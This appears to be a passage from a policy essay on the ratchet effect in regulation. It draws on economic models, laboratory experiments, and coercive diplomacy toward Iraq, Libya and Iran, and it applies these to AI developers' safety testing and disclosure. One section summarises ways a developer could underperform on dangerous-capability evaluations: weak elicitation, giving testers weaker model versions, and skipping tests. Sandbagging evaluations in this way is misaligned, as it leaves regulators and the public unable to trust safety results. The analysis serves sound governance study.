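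The firm in Kleit's model still invests because it can't be sure of getting relief. The agency always wants to enforce because it wants to please the congressional committee that controls its budget, and the firm doesn't know whether the president can overrule the agency. If late improvement costs twice as much as early improvement and the firm thinks it has an even chance of relief, then in the final period it makes three-quarters of the ideal early investment. A somewhat self-interested agency can therefore make a believable threat where a purely public-spirited one could not.

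Competition can reverse the incentive to hold back. In Puller's model, the regulator announces a standard, several firms do research, and the regulator revises the standard based on the results. A firm that gets ahead may want a stricter rule because it would hurt its rivals more than itself. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher energy standards. DuPont, a leader in alternatives to ozone-depleting chemicals, planned to stop making those chemicals ahead of schedule. Some analysts thought it hoped to speed up regulation that would hurt competitors without alternatives.

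Suppose that in the two-year example a compulsory higher level would also bring the company business worth 1.5 in year two, because its rivals would have to raise their prices. It would then volunteer for 0.55, less than it would need under a fixed standard. Puller finds that a regulator that can't commit can sometimes get more clean technology out of competing firms than one that can. With a single firm, the inability to commit only does harm, because the firm has less reason to cut its costs if the regulator will respond by asking for more. The regulator in Puller's model knows everything the firm knows, so the ratchet effect doesn't depend entirely on firms having private information.

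### What a binding promise costs

Full commitment removes the ratchet effect. Laffont and Tirole show that a regulator able to bind itself would offer the same terms in both years and ignore what it learned in the first. Freixas and colleagues point out that the power to commit can't make a planner worse off, since it could promise to do what it would have done anyway. They also observe that planners rarely commit. A new planner may not honor a predecessor's scheme, and detailed plans for many firms are expensive to write. A complete plan would also have to anticipate what planners learn over time.

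New information is an especially serious problem for AI rules. Suppose the regulator promises to keep the basic standard for both years, then learns during year one that the higher level would prevent harm worth 4 a year. If it keeps its promise and does nothing else, the public loses a net benefit of 3 in year two. A standard set at the wrong level can also make things worse than having no standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the developer of a general-purpose AI system and the firms that adapt it for specific uses. It finds that a weak standard binding only the adapting firms can reduce safety, while a suitable standard binding both groups can benefit both groups.

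The regulator and the company will therefore want to renegotiate. Any payment between 1 and 4 for reaching the higher level in year two would leave both better off than the original promise. But if the regulator sets the payment, it will offer only 1 to a company that has revealed a cost of 1. If the company had hidden its low cost in year one, the regulator would have assumed a cost of 2 and offered 2, giving the company a profit of 1 that is worth 0.9 in year one. The company therefore again needs 1.9 to volunteer, even though the regulator never forced a stricter standard on anyone.

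*Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* describes the same problem in a contract between a firm and its insurer. The contract requires inefficiently low employment in some circumstances so that the two can share risk while the firm stays honest about its circumstances. Once the firm's first hiring decision has revealed those circumstances, both sides gain by dropping the inefficient terms. But if the firm expects this, the terms no longer keep it honest.

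A commitment can allow the standard to change. Freixas and colleagues cite a result by the economist Bengt Holmström that a revision procedure announced in advance can work better than a fixed target, despite the ratchet effect. Laffont and Tirole mention a more limited arrangement that David Baron and David Besanko studied. The firm promises to stay, and the regulator promises only to treat it fairly in year two. Under that arrangement, firms with different costs can reveal those costs in year one.

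*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) identifies a rule under which the regulator caps how fast a firm may scale up a risky technology and adjusts the cap as new information arrives. Among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, this cap is the only one that a regulator could carry out without committing to it in advance. The result is encouraging for rules about the pace of development, but it doesn't settle how much a company should have to test or report.

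Competition for a party's services can partly replace a promise not to raise demands on it. Roland and Sekkat argue in *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market* that a socialist government can't credibly make such a promise because it is the only employer of managers. Its promises become more credible once managers can leave for private firms. In laboratory tests reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) also found that competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect. Competition helps an AI developer more against a demanding customer than against a regulator, because the developer can find other customers but can't choose another regulator without leaving the market.

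### The disclosure penalty for AI developers

AI developers face a version of the two-year problem when they decide how thoroughly to test a model and how much to publish. If a published test shows that the model is dangerous, officials may respond with a new rule. Officials may also learn from the publication that the test is affordable and then require it. Only the second response is ratcheting, but both possibilities give developers a reason to test less.

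CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (September 2026) reports that no broad US law requires developers to publish alarming AI behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that without rules on documentation and outside scrutiny, developers in safety-critical fields have a "perverse incentive" to suppress evidence of danger.

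A company can suppress information without hiding a finished report. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways a company could underperform on tests for dangerous capabilities, including making little effort to draw out what a model can do, giving outside testers a weaker version, and skipping relevant tests. These resemble the idle factory's low output. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to share stress-test results that make their safeguards look weak.

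These are arguments about incentives, and nobody appears to have measured how much testing developers hold back. This would be hard to measure, because a test that a company decided not to run leaves no result. Restrictions on publication are easier to see, but companies can have other reasons for them. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* ("Control Instead of Safety"), which relays a Reuters report from October 2026, describes efforts by Anthropic and OpenAI to control what outside evaluators publish about their models. The companies say they are concerned about trade secrets. The same control would let them withhold findings that might lead to new rules, but the report doesn't show that this is their aim.

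In some recent cases, a company's candor has become an argument for regulating it. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, quoted warnings of catastrophic risk from Anthropic's draft prospectus and argued that the company should not sell shares until Congress had created a licensing system. Anthropic went public in November anyway. Companies must disclose risks in a prospectus, so the disclosure was not purely voluntary, and the piece called for the same restriction on every frontier developer.

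AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a blog post from September, reports that the sponsors of a Senate bill cited Anthropic's disclosure that its models had assisted in weapons research. The bill would require developers to design their products to minimize catastrophic risks and to submit to federal assessments. If the account is right, the disclosure helped build the case for a new duty. This is hard to call a penalty, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for federal regulation. The post's tone toward the companies is openly suspicious, and it presents their support for new rules as self-serving.

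Companies' requests for stricter rules are the main evidence against a simple ratchet effect in AI. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI call for regulation and independent testing before release. Grande's *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that they repeated their calls on November 30 and pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. A company worried only about ratcheting would not advertise expensive voluntary restraint while asking for more regulation.

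AI companies may ask for strict rules because, as in Puller's model, the rules could burden their competitors more. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* notes that the companies' warnings come as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download and modify, erode their lead. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told the outlet that many of the safety views are "very genuinely held" but that the companies are commercially vulnerable. Safety concerns and commercial interest would both lead a company to ask for rules, so the requests alone aren't evidence for one motive over the other.

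The disclosure penalty is therefore probably largest when a finding leads to a demand on one developer alone. A delayed launch, like the one the government requested for GPT-5.6 in June, costs the developer sales while its rivals keep selling. A general testing requirement costs rivals money too, and may cost them more. So a developer could sincerely support a testing law and still hesitate to show officials an alarming result a week before a launch.

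Governments could make it harder for developers to withhold information, or less risky to disclose it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* favors mandatory documentation that outsiders can examine, so that a developer can't avoid scrutiny by keeping no records. Mandatory documentation would work better against missing reports than against halfhearted tests, since a company can fully document a weak test.

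*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much evaluators who work inside a developer should tell the public. If they publish nothing, not even that a review took place, developers may be more willing to host one, but the public cannot hold developers to account. Evaluators could instead publish a summary of the findings without the detailed evidence. Under either option, the ratchet effect remains if the regulator sees the full results and can raise its demands in response.

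Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbors, which protect a company from liability for what it reports. A safe harbor could stop a court from penalizing a developer for a candid report, but it wouldn't stop a legislature from requiring more tests the following year.

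## Experiments on assurances and on held-back effort

Held-back effort is easier to measure in a laboratory, where an experimenter can find out what people can do and then see how much of it they show. Economists have studied the ratchet effect this way since the 1990s, mostly with students playing workers and bosses. Political scientists have tested whether a record of restraint makes a demander's promises easier to believe. Most of these experiments test whether targets fear growing demands, and far fewer test whether demanders actually raise them.

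### A record of restraint

In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to imagine advising the president during a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognize its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, an uninhabited chain that Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatens "more active measures" if the United States refuses, which the president's experts take to mean harassing American patrols in nearby waters. It also says it looks forward to peaceful relations once the dispute is over.

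The researchers randomly varied how China had treated Vietnam after the two countries agreed in 2020 to divide the Paracel Islands, and whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region. Some respondents read that China had kept to the deal, and others read that it had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate, which is close to ratcheting.

Respondents rated how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how likely it was to challenge American forces even if the United States gave in. They also chose one of four responses, ranging from accepting the demand to rejecting it even if more than 100 Americans died.

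| Detail in the scenario | Belief in the threat (five-point scale) | Belief in the assurance (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | no clear change | +0.34 | −0.29 |
| China had military superiority | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

The good record made respondents an estimated 13 percent less willing to resist. It did not weaken the threat, so a demander can apparently show restraint without looking soft. The record also helped a strong China about as much as a weak one.

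The good record only moved the average answer from slightly pessimistic to almost exactly "as likely as not" that China would challenge American forces anyway, so people still didn't trust China. The gain of 0.34 points is also small compared with the variation among respondents' answers, which was typically about 1.2 points.

China's military superiority reduced resistance overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. Cebul and colleagues warn that this may not be true in other settings. Their typical respondent was unsure whether China would carry out its threat, so superiority could make the threat more believable. An AI developer rarely doubts that a government can cancel a contract or impose a fine, so more power might add little to the threat and still make the assurance harder to believe.

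The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of reputation. Every respondent read about either a good record or a bad one, so the results can't show whether restraint earned trust or pressing Vietnam destroyed it. The survey's wording, reproduced in Cebul and colleagues' appendix, also contributed to the result. Respondents in the bad-record group read that Vietnam doubted China would "ever be satisfied with a compromise accord," which comes close to giving them the answer. The question about the assurance asked whether China would challenge American forces, not whether it would demand more islands, so it measures fear of being punished despite complying more directly than fear of a larger demand.

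The respondents were also members of the public, not officials. To approximate policymakers, the researchers reran the analysis on the 296 respondents over 40 with a college degree. In this group, the good record reduced willingness to resist by about 50 percent more than in the full sample, and China's military superiority no longer had a clear effect. The researchers suggest that such people think further ahead. That is plausible, but the differences could be due to chance in a group this small, and many people over 40 with degrees have never negotiated with a government.

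A demander that breaks a public assurance may also lose support at home. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues used a survey experiment to study how the public reacts when a president promises to stay out of a foreign conflict and then enters it. Cebul and colleagues cite the results as evidence that leaders do lose support this way. This would make a public assurance a weak form of commitment. But a regulator asking an AI developer for two more tests is less visible than a war, and voters may not notice it unless the developer complains publicly.

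### Hiding ability in the laboratory

The earliest laboratory test of the ratchet effect found little sign of it. In *The Ratchet Principle in a Principal Agent Game with Unknown Costs*, Chaudhuri (1997) had one player set a production quota in each of two periods for another player, whose costs were equally likely to be high or low. The quota setter made no promise about the second quota. Producers very often revealed their true costs, even though hiding them was the better strategy, and quota setters frequently didn't take advantage of this.

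Cardella and Depew (2016) point out in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* that producers who seldom face a higher quota have little reason to hold back. Charness and colleagues suspect instead that the game was too complicated and that its abstract description made it harder to learn.

In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) had Chinese students and managers, some of whom had dealt with real planners, play the roles of firms and planners in a planned economy. The firms learned only gradually to hide high productivity, and at no point did all of them do so.

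Multiplying the payments by five led more people to play strategically from the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers, rather than in neutral language, did the same for participants who were managers in real life but made little difference to students. Experiments with inexperienced players and small payments may therefore understate how much real firms hold back, at least early in a relationship. A frontier developer has far more at stake than a student, and it can hire people to anticipate the regulator's next move.

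Charness and colleagues got much stronger results from a simpler game. Students in France played firms that rent out a food stand and workers who run it. Students played the third of workers who were talented, and a computer played the rest. In the first week the rent was always 15, and the worker chose low or high output. After seeing the output, but not the worker's talent, the firm set the rent for the next two weeks at either 30 or 66. Only a talented worker could make money at 66.

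A talented worker who produced a lot in the first week earned 35, and then 34 if the firm raised the rent, for a total of 69. One who held back earned 22.5 in the first week, and then 70 if the rent stayed low, for a total of 92.5. Talented workers chose high output 93 percent of the time in practice rounds that ended after the first week, but chose low output in 61 percent of cases when the second stage followed.

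Four of the 14 talented workers never learned to hold back and always produced as much as they could. Most of the others took a few rounds to learn. Given how firms actually set their rents, a worker who held back could expect about 88 in total, compared with about 72 for one who didn't.

Morita and Mori (2020), in *A discount factor and the ratchet effect*, repeated the game with students in Japan and found that they hid in 37 percent of cases, less often than players in France. Students who rated their own mathematical ability more highly hid more often. Hiding was about equally profitable in both countries, so the lower figure probably reflects players who didn't work out the best strategy.

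Cardella and Depew had participants do real work instead of choosing between low and high output. Students at Texas Tech University stuffed fundraising letters into envelopes for two ten-minute periods at 20 cents per envelope. One group had no reason to hold back, and its members averaged about 35 envelopes in the first period. In another group, anyone who stuffed more than 29 in the first period would earn only 10 cents per envelope in the second. Members of that group averaged about 29 in the first period.

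In the group with the pay cut, 71 percent stopped at or below 29, compared with 24 percent of those who faced no cut. If about a quarter of the students couldn't have gone above 29 anyway, roughly six in ten of the rest held back. That is close to the figure from the French experiment, which used a completely different task.

Nobody decided whether to cut the rate, and the students knew the rule before they started, so this was not ratcheting. The experiment shows that people hold back when they know that good performance will bring them worse terms later. It also shows that announcing a rule in advance doesn't prevent the ratchet effect if the rule ties later terms to current performance.

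Cardella and Depew also found that students who had restricted their output were less productive later, probably because they had practiced less. Students with no pay cut to fear improved from about 35 envelopes in the first period to about 45 in the second. Safety testing also takes practice, so a developer that skimps on tests this year may be worse at testing next year, even if it no longer has a reason to skimp.

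Evidence from real workplaces is thinner, because researchers rarely know how much workers could have done. Charness and colleagues quote a worker at an American tire plant around 1930, where the company had cut the pay rate as soon as people earned $12 a day, and workers kept their earnings to $7 from then on. Cardella and Depew describe a field experiment by Bellemare and Shearer at a tree-planting firm, where workers planted less during a trial period when low output could earn them a better rate later. They also mention a study of farm contracts that found little evidence of the effect.

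### What made people stop hiding

In the French experiment, competition reduced the hiding of talent, but the reason depended on who was competing. When two firms competed for each worker, talented workers never held back. A worker facing a high rent could go to the other firm, so firms raised the rent on only 30 percent of the workers who had revealed their talent. Nearly all of these workers received at least one offer with a low rent.

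When two workers competed for each firm, only 12 percent of talented workers held back, yet firms raised the rent on 94 percent of those who revealed their talent. These workers may have accepted the higher rent to keep their place, since firms turned to the other worker first after 37 percent of low outputs but only 9 percent of high ones. A government choosing between rival AI developers could similarly see every developer showing its best work and conclude that none of them fears ratcheting, when they fear losing the contract more.

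Uncertainty about the future had a similarly large effect. In two further versions of their experiment, Morita and Mori gave the second stage only a 50 percent or 20 percent chance of happening, and hiding almost disappeared.

| Version of the game | Talented workers who held back | Firms that raised the rent after high output |
|---|---|---|
| Charness and colleagues: one worker per firm | 61% | 92% |
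| Charness and colleagues: two firms per worker | 0% | 30% |
| Charness and colleagues: two workers per firm | 12% | 94% |
| Morita and Mori: second stage certain | 37% | 81% |
| Morita and Mori: 50% chance of a second stage | 4% | 72% |
| Morita and Mori: 20% chance of a second stage | 5% | 84% |

The theory behind the experiment predicted that talented workers would still hide at 50 percent. Hiding cost 12.5 in the first week and could save 36 later, so half a chance of saving 36 should have been enough. But firms in that version sometimes left the rent low after high output and sometimes raised it after low output. Hiding therefore saved only about 9 on average, less than it cost, so the workers who didn't hide made the better choice. The comparison involves few people, and the difference between the versions falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance when each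 worker counts as one observation.

In bargaining models, demands rise faster when officials expect to leave office soon. The Japanese results suggest that a short relationship also gives targets less reason to hold back effort. This may not apply to AI developers, because the relationship in the experiment ended, while an agency keeps a developer's test results after the officials who requested them leave.

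People also held back less when they were judged as a group. In another version of the envelope experiment, students worked in groups of seven, and everyone's pay rate fell if at least four of them finished more than 29 envelopes. Each student could hope that the others would hold back. Only 29 percent of students finished 29 or fewer, about the same share as when there was no threat of a cut. When the groups could talk for three minutes beforehand, the share rose to 53 percent, even though students couldn't see each other's output or enforce a promise to slow down.

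A regulator might take this as a reason to base requirements on what the whole industry achieves instead of on each developer's own results. That would work best in an industry with many firms that rarely talk to one another. The White House Accord was signed by a few companies acting together, so the version of the experiment in which students could talk is probably the closer match. Unlike the companies, though, the students could agree to slow down without worrying about antitrust law or about a rival releasing a better model.

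### Whether demanders ask for more

Fewer experiments have examined the demander's behavior, and their results are mixed. Chaudhuri found that players often left quotas alone when they could profitably have raised them. In the basic version of the rent game, by contrast, French firms raised the rent after 92 percent of high outputs and Japanese firms after 81 percent. Much of the difference is probably due to the rent game being simpler, since its players only had to see that a worker who produced a lot could afford to pay more.

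The rent game shows what demanders do both when the target performs well and when it doesn't, a comparison missing from most real disputes. After low output, French firms raised the rent only 12 percent of the time and Japanese firms 9 percent. Firms knew nothing about a worker except the output, so output must explain why they raised the rent more often after high output. Most of those increases would therefore not have happened without the good performance.

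Evidence that a worker could bear a higher rent led firms to raise it, but the worker's acceptance of the first demand was not enough. Nearly every worker accepted the initial rent of 15, including the less talented ones, and most of those who then produced little kept a low rent. This fits Tirole's result that acceptance alone gives a demander no reason to ask for more, although neither experiment was designed to test it.

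Firms that could turn to a second worker were the exception. They raised the rent after 46 percent of low outputs, even though low output was weak evidence of whether the worker could afford the increase. If the worker refused, the firm could make the same offer to the other one. A customer with several AI suppliers could likewise test how much each will accept, with little risk to itself.

The people playing firms kept the extra rent, so they resemble a customer seeking a lower price more than a regulator. An official who demands another safety test doesn't receive the money it costs, and may be criticized for asking too little as well as too much. The players were also students who earned modest sums, around €14 in France and 2,800 yen in Japan. None of these experiments used AI developers, regulators or procurement officers as subjects.

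Players in the rent game also changed partners after every round, so a firm that left the rent low couldn't use its restraint to win the next worker's trust. Cebul and colleagues tested the effect of a record of restraint, but they measured only what people said they would advise, and the demander was fictional. Repeating the rent game with workers who can see how a firm treated earlier workers would show whether a good record leads talented workers to stop hiding their ability, and whether firms would give up the extra rent to earn one.

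## The record of threats between states

A government deciding whether to give in to another can look at how earlier threats ended, which the players in the rent game couldn't do. Political scientists have cataloged two centuries of disputes between states, and the catalogs show how often a state that yields soon faces another challenge. They contain little information about whether the second demand was larger than the first. Archives are more useful for that, and they sometimes show what leaders expected when they yielded.

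### Whether yielding brings another challenge

In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) used records of 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. For each pair of states in each year, they noted whether one had started a dispute with the other, and whether the target had recently yielded in a dispute without using force. Yielding counted in full the following year, then lost a tenth of its original weight each year until it no longer counted after a decade.

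| Comparison | Difference in the likelihood of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Target yielded last year, compared with no yielding in ten years | More than 2.5 times as likely |
| Same, allowing for how many disputes the target gets into | More than twice as likely |
| Same, leaving out the state that the target yielded to | About 60% more likely |
| Target yielded over territory last year (new territorial challenges only) | More than 15 times as likely |
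| Target has won no fight in ten years, compared with one that fought and won last year | 50% more likely |

States that get into many disputes have more chances both to yield and to face new challenges, so the estimate falls once the analysis accounts for the target's record of disputes. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also controlled for how much power the two states had and whether they were neighbors, allies, democracies or major powers. The result held when they used a different set of crises and when they compared each pair of states only with itself over time.

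The comparison within pairs is especially useful because the measure of relative power shows how unequal two states are, but not which one is stronger. Weak states may yield often and also attract challenges, even if nobody remembers that they yielded. Comparing a pair with itself over time removes lasting differences like this, but not a temporary weakness, such as an empty treasury, that makes a state yield one year and tempts a neighbor the next. The study therefore provides good but not conclusive evidence that yielding itself brings new challenges. Even after it doubles, the chance that one particular state will challenge another in a given year is small, since the records contain only about a dozen disputes a year worldwide.

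A challenger can return without demanding more than before. In theory, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo expect challengers to demand more from a state that has yielded, and to do so more often. But they say statistics can't test the prediction about size, because nobody can observe what the challenger would have demanded if the target had stood firm. The same problem makes it hard to tell whether a company's compliance caused a regulator's next request.

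Their result can be reconciled with Tirole's finding that acceptance alone gives a demander no reason to ask for more. In Tirole's model a target that refuses leaves for good, but a state that refuses can be challenged again the next year. A challenger can therefore choose between a neighbor that yielded and one that resisted, and the one that yielded is the better prospect. Yielding can attract challenges without making any single demand larger. A regulator with an informal request and five AI developers to choose from might likewise start with the one that agreed last time.

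The fifteenfold figure for territory is a poor guide to regulation. Yielding on other issues had a far smaller effect on new territorial challenges, and that effect could have been due to chance. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found a pattern like the territorial one in disputes over who governs a state, but not in disputes over policy. They suggest this may be because the policy category contains too many different kinds of dispute. A demand that a company test its models is more like a policy dispute than a border dispute. Replacing the leader who yielded made no measurable difference.

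Some scholars doubt that leaders pay attention to such records. Daryl Press studied Europe in the 1930s and the Cold War and found that leaders judged their opponents by power and interests, not by past retreats. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that the retreats had shaped those judgments before each crisis began. Argentina's foreign minister, for example, concluded from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that it would not fight for the Falkland Islands. The Argentines discussed those precedents before they invaded in 1982, so a historian who read only the records of the crisis would miss them. Britain then sent a fleet and retook the islands, which shows that a demander can read too much into a target's earlier concessions.

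Targets seem to take the risk of a second demand into account. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, examined more than 200 coercive threats and found that demanders with limited ability to make new challenges succeeded more often. This supports the idea that states yield more readily when they don't expect further demands from the same state. However, this evidence about targets' behavior doesn't establish whether the less constrained demanders made further demands.

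Counting how often states came back with further demands would be difficult even with good data. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) catalogs 210 episodes in which one state threatened force to make another change something. A new demand gets its own entry only if a new threat comes with it. Britain and France made a new threat with each new demand on Germany over reparations after the First World War, so those crises fill several entries. Japan backed a long list of demands on China in 1936 with one threat, so the list is a single entry. A state that kept adding demands under an old threat could therefore look as if it had asked only once. The catalog also leaves out demands that a state only hinted at, which is how officials often make requests of companies.

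A government that gives in to one group may face demands from others. The political scientist Barbara Walter has argued that states with several ethnic minorities often answer separatists with violence to deter similar demands. *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War* (2018) tests a narrower version of this argument on ethnic groups in 120 states between 1946 and 2013. It finds evidence that sharing power with one group sets off further conflicts only when the government concedes after fighting, and particularly among groups with grievances of their own. Presumably, only concessions made after fighting show other groups that fighting works. This is imitation rather than ratcheting, because the new demands come from different groups. Still, a company that settles with one state attorney general after a long lawsuit might expect similar demands from the other 49.

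### Iraq and South Africa

Pauly reports that American threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts. Threats over nuclear programs did better, and 15 of 21 produced at least some concession. These cases are a biased sample for studying broken promises, because a state that nobody trusts won't win the concession and so never gets the chance to break its word. Targets will therefore fear further demands more often than historians can observe such demands.

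Iraq gave up its weapons, but the sanctions against it continued. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations tied the sanctions to the removal of Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Pauly uses recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, later captured by American forces, to trace what Saddam expected. Iraq secretly destroyed most of what it hadn't declared and told inspectors only what it thought they already knew. Saddam hoped the inspections would be short. By August 1991 he was complaining that he had given up everything and hadn't received even a piece of bread in return.

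In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, but the sanctions stayed. The following year, Saddam moved troops toward Kuwait, hoping to trade their withdrawal for relief, and had to back down. Then in August 1995 his son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who knew the weapons programs firsthand, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraq locked boxes of weapons documents in a henhouse on Kamil's farm, so that he would be blamed, and tipped off the inspectors. A later CIA review concluded that this was a real attempt to come clean and that major concealment ended that year. At the time, however, the inspectors found work in the documents that they hadn't suspected, and took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding still more. They opened an investigation into Iraq's methods of concealment and asked to see military sites and Saddam's palaces.

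Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq would face sanctions whether or not it admitted inspectors. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright publicly rejected the idea that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and that October Congress made removing Saddam's government official American policy.

The demands on Iraq grew, but compliance probably didn't cause most of the growth. Inspectors asked to visit palaces largely because they had found out that Iraq had lied. The United States demanded a new government out of a hostility to Saddam that had little to do with how many weapons he destroyed, and it would probably still have wanted him gone if he had refused every inspection. The reason for the growing demands hardly mattered to Saddam, who revealed as little as possible, much as a factory manager does when targets rise.

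Iraq also destroyed weapons and records in secret, which left it unable to prove later that the weapons were gone. An AI developer that quietly fixed a dangerous flaw and deleted the test results would have the same trouble convincing a regulator that the flaw was fixed.

Inspectors treated South Africa differently. For years the country had refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because its leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about nuclear weapons. It joined in 1991 after secretly dismantling six bombs. According to Pauly, South Africa declared a few hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to the International Atomic Energy Agency and didn't mention the bombs. The inspectors could guess what the uranium had been for. But the treaty didn't oblige South Africa to explain its past, so they checked only that it had declared all its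 nuclear material.

The agency did not add weapons experts or begin verifying that the arsenal was gone until President F. W. de Klerk voluntarily revealed the bombs in March 1993. Sticking to the written requirement did little harm, though it might have done a great deal if South Africa had kept a bomb. The inspectors' restraint does not explain the disarmament itself, because South Africa's leaders gave up the weapons mainly for domestic reasons, including a racist fear of leaving them to a Black-majority government.

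### Libya

The United States and Britain told Libya about their later demand before it met the first, so its case only resembles ratcheting. In August 1998 they offered to lift United Nations sanctions if Libya surrendered two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, while American sanctions would remain until Libya dealt with its weapons. Libya surrendered the suspects, and the United States then pressed it to give up its nuclear program. Overall, the demands on Libya had shrunk, because the United States stopped insisting that Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, lose power.

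Qaddafi still feared a trap. In the early 2000s, while talking to American and British officials about better relations, he spent at least $100 million on equipment for enriching uranium. In October 2003 American and British intelligence officers intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. They removed the parts, let the ship sail on, and privately told the Libyans what they had done. Libya admitted inspectors within two weeks, but it still hid much of the nuclear program. In November the Americans gave Libya a recording of its nuclear chief discussing centrifuges with his supplier, along with a friendly letter from President George W. Bush. During the inspectors' second visit, in December, the Libyans handed over their designs for a nuclear warhead.

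The negotiators also kept the talks secret from Israel and from officials in Washington who might have wrecked them. Qaddafi's son said the discreet handling of the ship persuaded his father that the other side was sincere. The son's testimony is more valuable than the negotiators' accounts of their own skill, though he had reasons to make his father's decision look wise.

Fear alone did not produce the deal with Libya, though Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, preferred to credit the invasion of Iraq. The invasion surely frightened Qaddafi, but the talks began before it, and Libya kept importing equipment for months after it. When the Americans announced on December 14 that they had captured Saddam, Qaddafi hesitated over the nearly complete agreement. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, spent half an hour on the phone reassuring him, and Libya announced its disarmament on December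 19. Pauly reads the episode as evidence that a stronger threat increases the need for assurance. The threat may also have made Qaddafi willing to bargain.

Relations improved for several years, and in 2006 Britain signed a joint letter promising not to use force against Libya. But in 2011, when Qaddafi threatened to crush an uprising, Britain and the United States joined the bombing campaign that helped topple him. Memoirs by Barack Obama and several of his advisers suggest that the disarmament deal played almost no part in the American decision. A few junior staff members warned that countries such as Iran might conclude they needed nuclear weapons. The attack was a response to a new crisis rather than a second demand that grew out of the first concession. The leaders who ordered it hadn't made the original promise and barely discussed it.

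### Iran

Iran made its first major nuclear concessions without any American assurance. In 2003, with American troops in two neighboring countries, it suspended uranium enrichment and closed its organized weapons program, but secretly continued some weapons research. Saddam had readmitted inspectors in late 2002 under similar pressure. Pauly acknowledges that neither decision fits the theory that targets need assurances. A severe enough threat can apparently win compliance from a target that doesn't trust the demander, but Iran's compliance was partial and didn't last. Talks with three European governments failed in 2005, partly because the United States stayed out of them and Iran doubted that a deal without the Americans would stop the pressure.

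By 2015 the United States had eased one important demand on Iran. The Bush administration had wanted enrichment to stop, but the Obama administration agreed to let a small program continue under close inspection. In return for relief from nuclear sanctions, Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges and ship out nearly all its enriched uranium. Harsh sanctions had helped persuade Iran to negotiate. Its economy shrank by 9 percent between 2012 and 2014.

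Iran's negotiators worried that the United States would lift sanctions and then restore them under a different justification, so they asked for annexes listing exactly which companies and people would get relief. The final text made it a violation to reimpose the same sanctions on different grounds. The last part to be settled was a new United Nations resolution that separated the nuclear sanctions from restrictions on missiles.

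They also asked an American official what would happen if a Republican became president. Congress could have blocked relief much sooner than that, so the White House negotiated a law that limited Congress's role by requiring opponents to win a two-thirds majority in both chambers to stop the deal. To restrain Israel, which had considered bombing Iran, Washington shared its own military plans and sent a stream of senior visitors, because it thought Israel wouldn't attack while they were there. The negotiators didn't insist that Iran confess to its past weapons work, most of which they already knew about.

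These precautions protected the deal from Congress but not from the next president. In 2018 the Trump administration left the agreement and restored sanctions to get more concessions, which Iran refused to make. The demands had grown, though the agreement scheduled no increase. But 47 Republican senators had warned Iran in an open letter in 2015 that a future president could cancel the deal. Opponents had wanted more from the beginning and would probably have asked for it even if Iran had never signed. The episode is therefore a better example of a promise that lasted only while the people who made it were in office than of ratcheting.

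American negotiators had thought that the other signatories would hold the United States to the deal. Colin Kahl, one of Obama's officials, told Pauly that Iran expected the United States to be isolated if it broke its word. But the United States could undo much of the sanctions relief by itself, because it could penalize foreign companies that did business with Iran. Adding signatories protects a target only if they can replace the benefits that one of them withdraws.

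In a smaller bargain in September 2023, Iran released five American detainees in exchange for access to $6 billion of its own money, to be held in Qatar. After Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel the next month, the United States had Qatar freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it. In June 2025, while the United States and Iran were negotiating a new nuclear agreement, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

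### Japan in 1941

Japan and the United States never reached a deal, so there is no successful assurance to study. President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and the freeze soon cut off American oil. Pauly quotes a description of the policy as an attempt to "slip a noose around Japan's neck and give it a jerk now and then." Anyone who plans to repeat a threat can hardly promise that one concession will end it.

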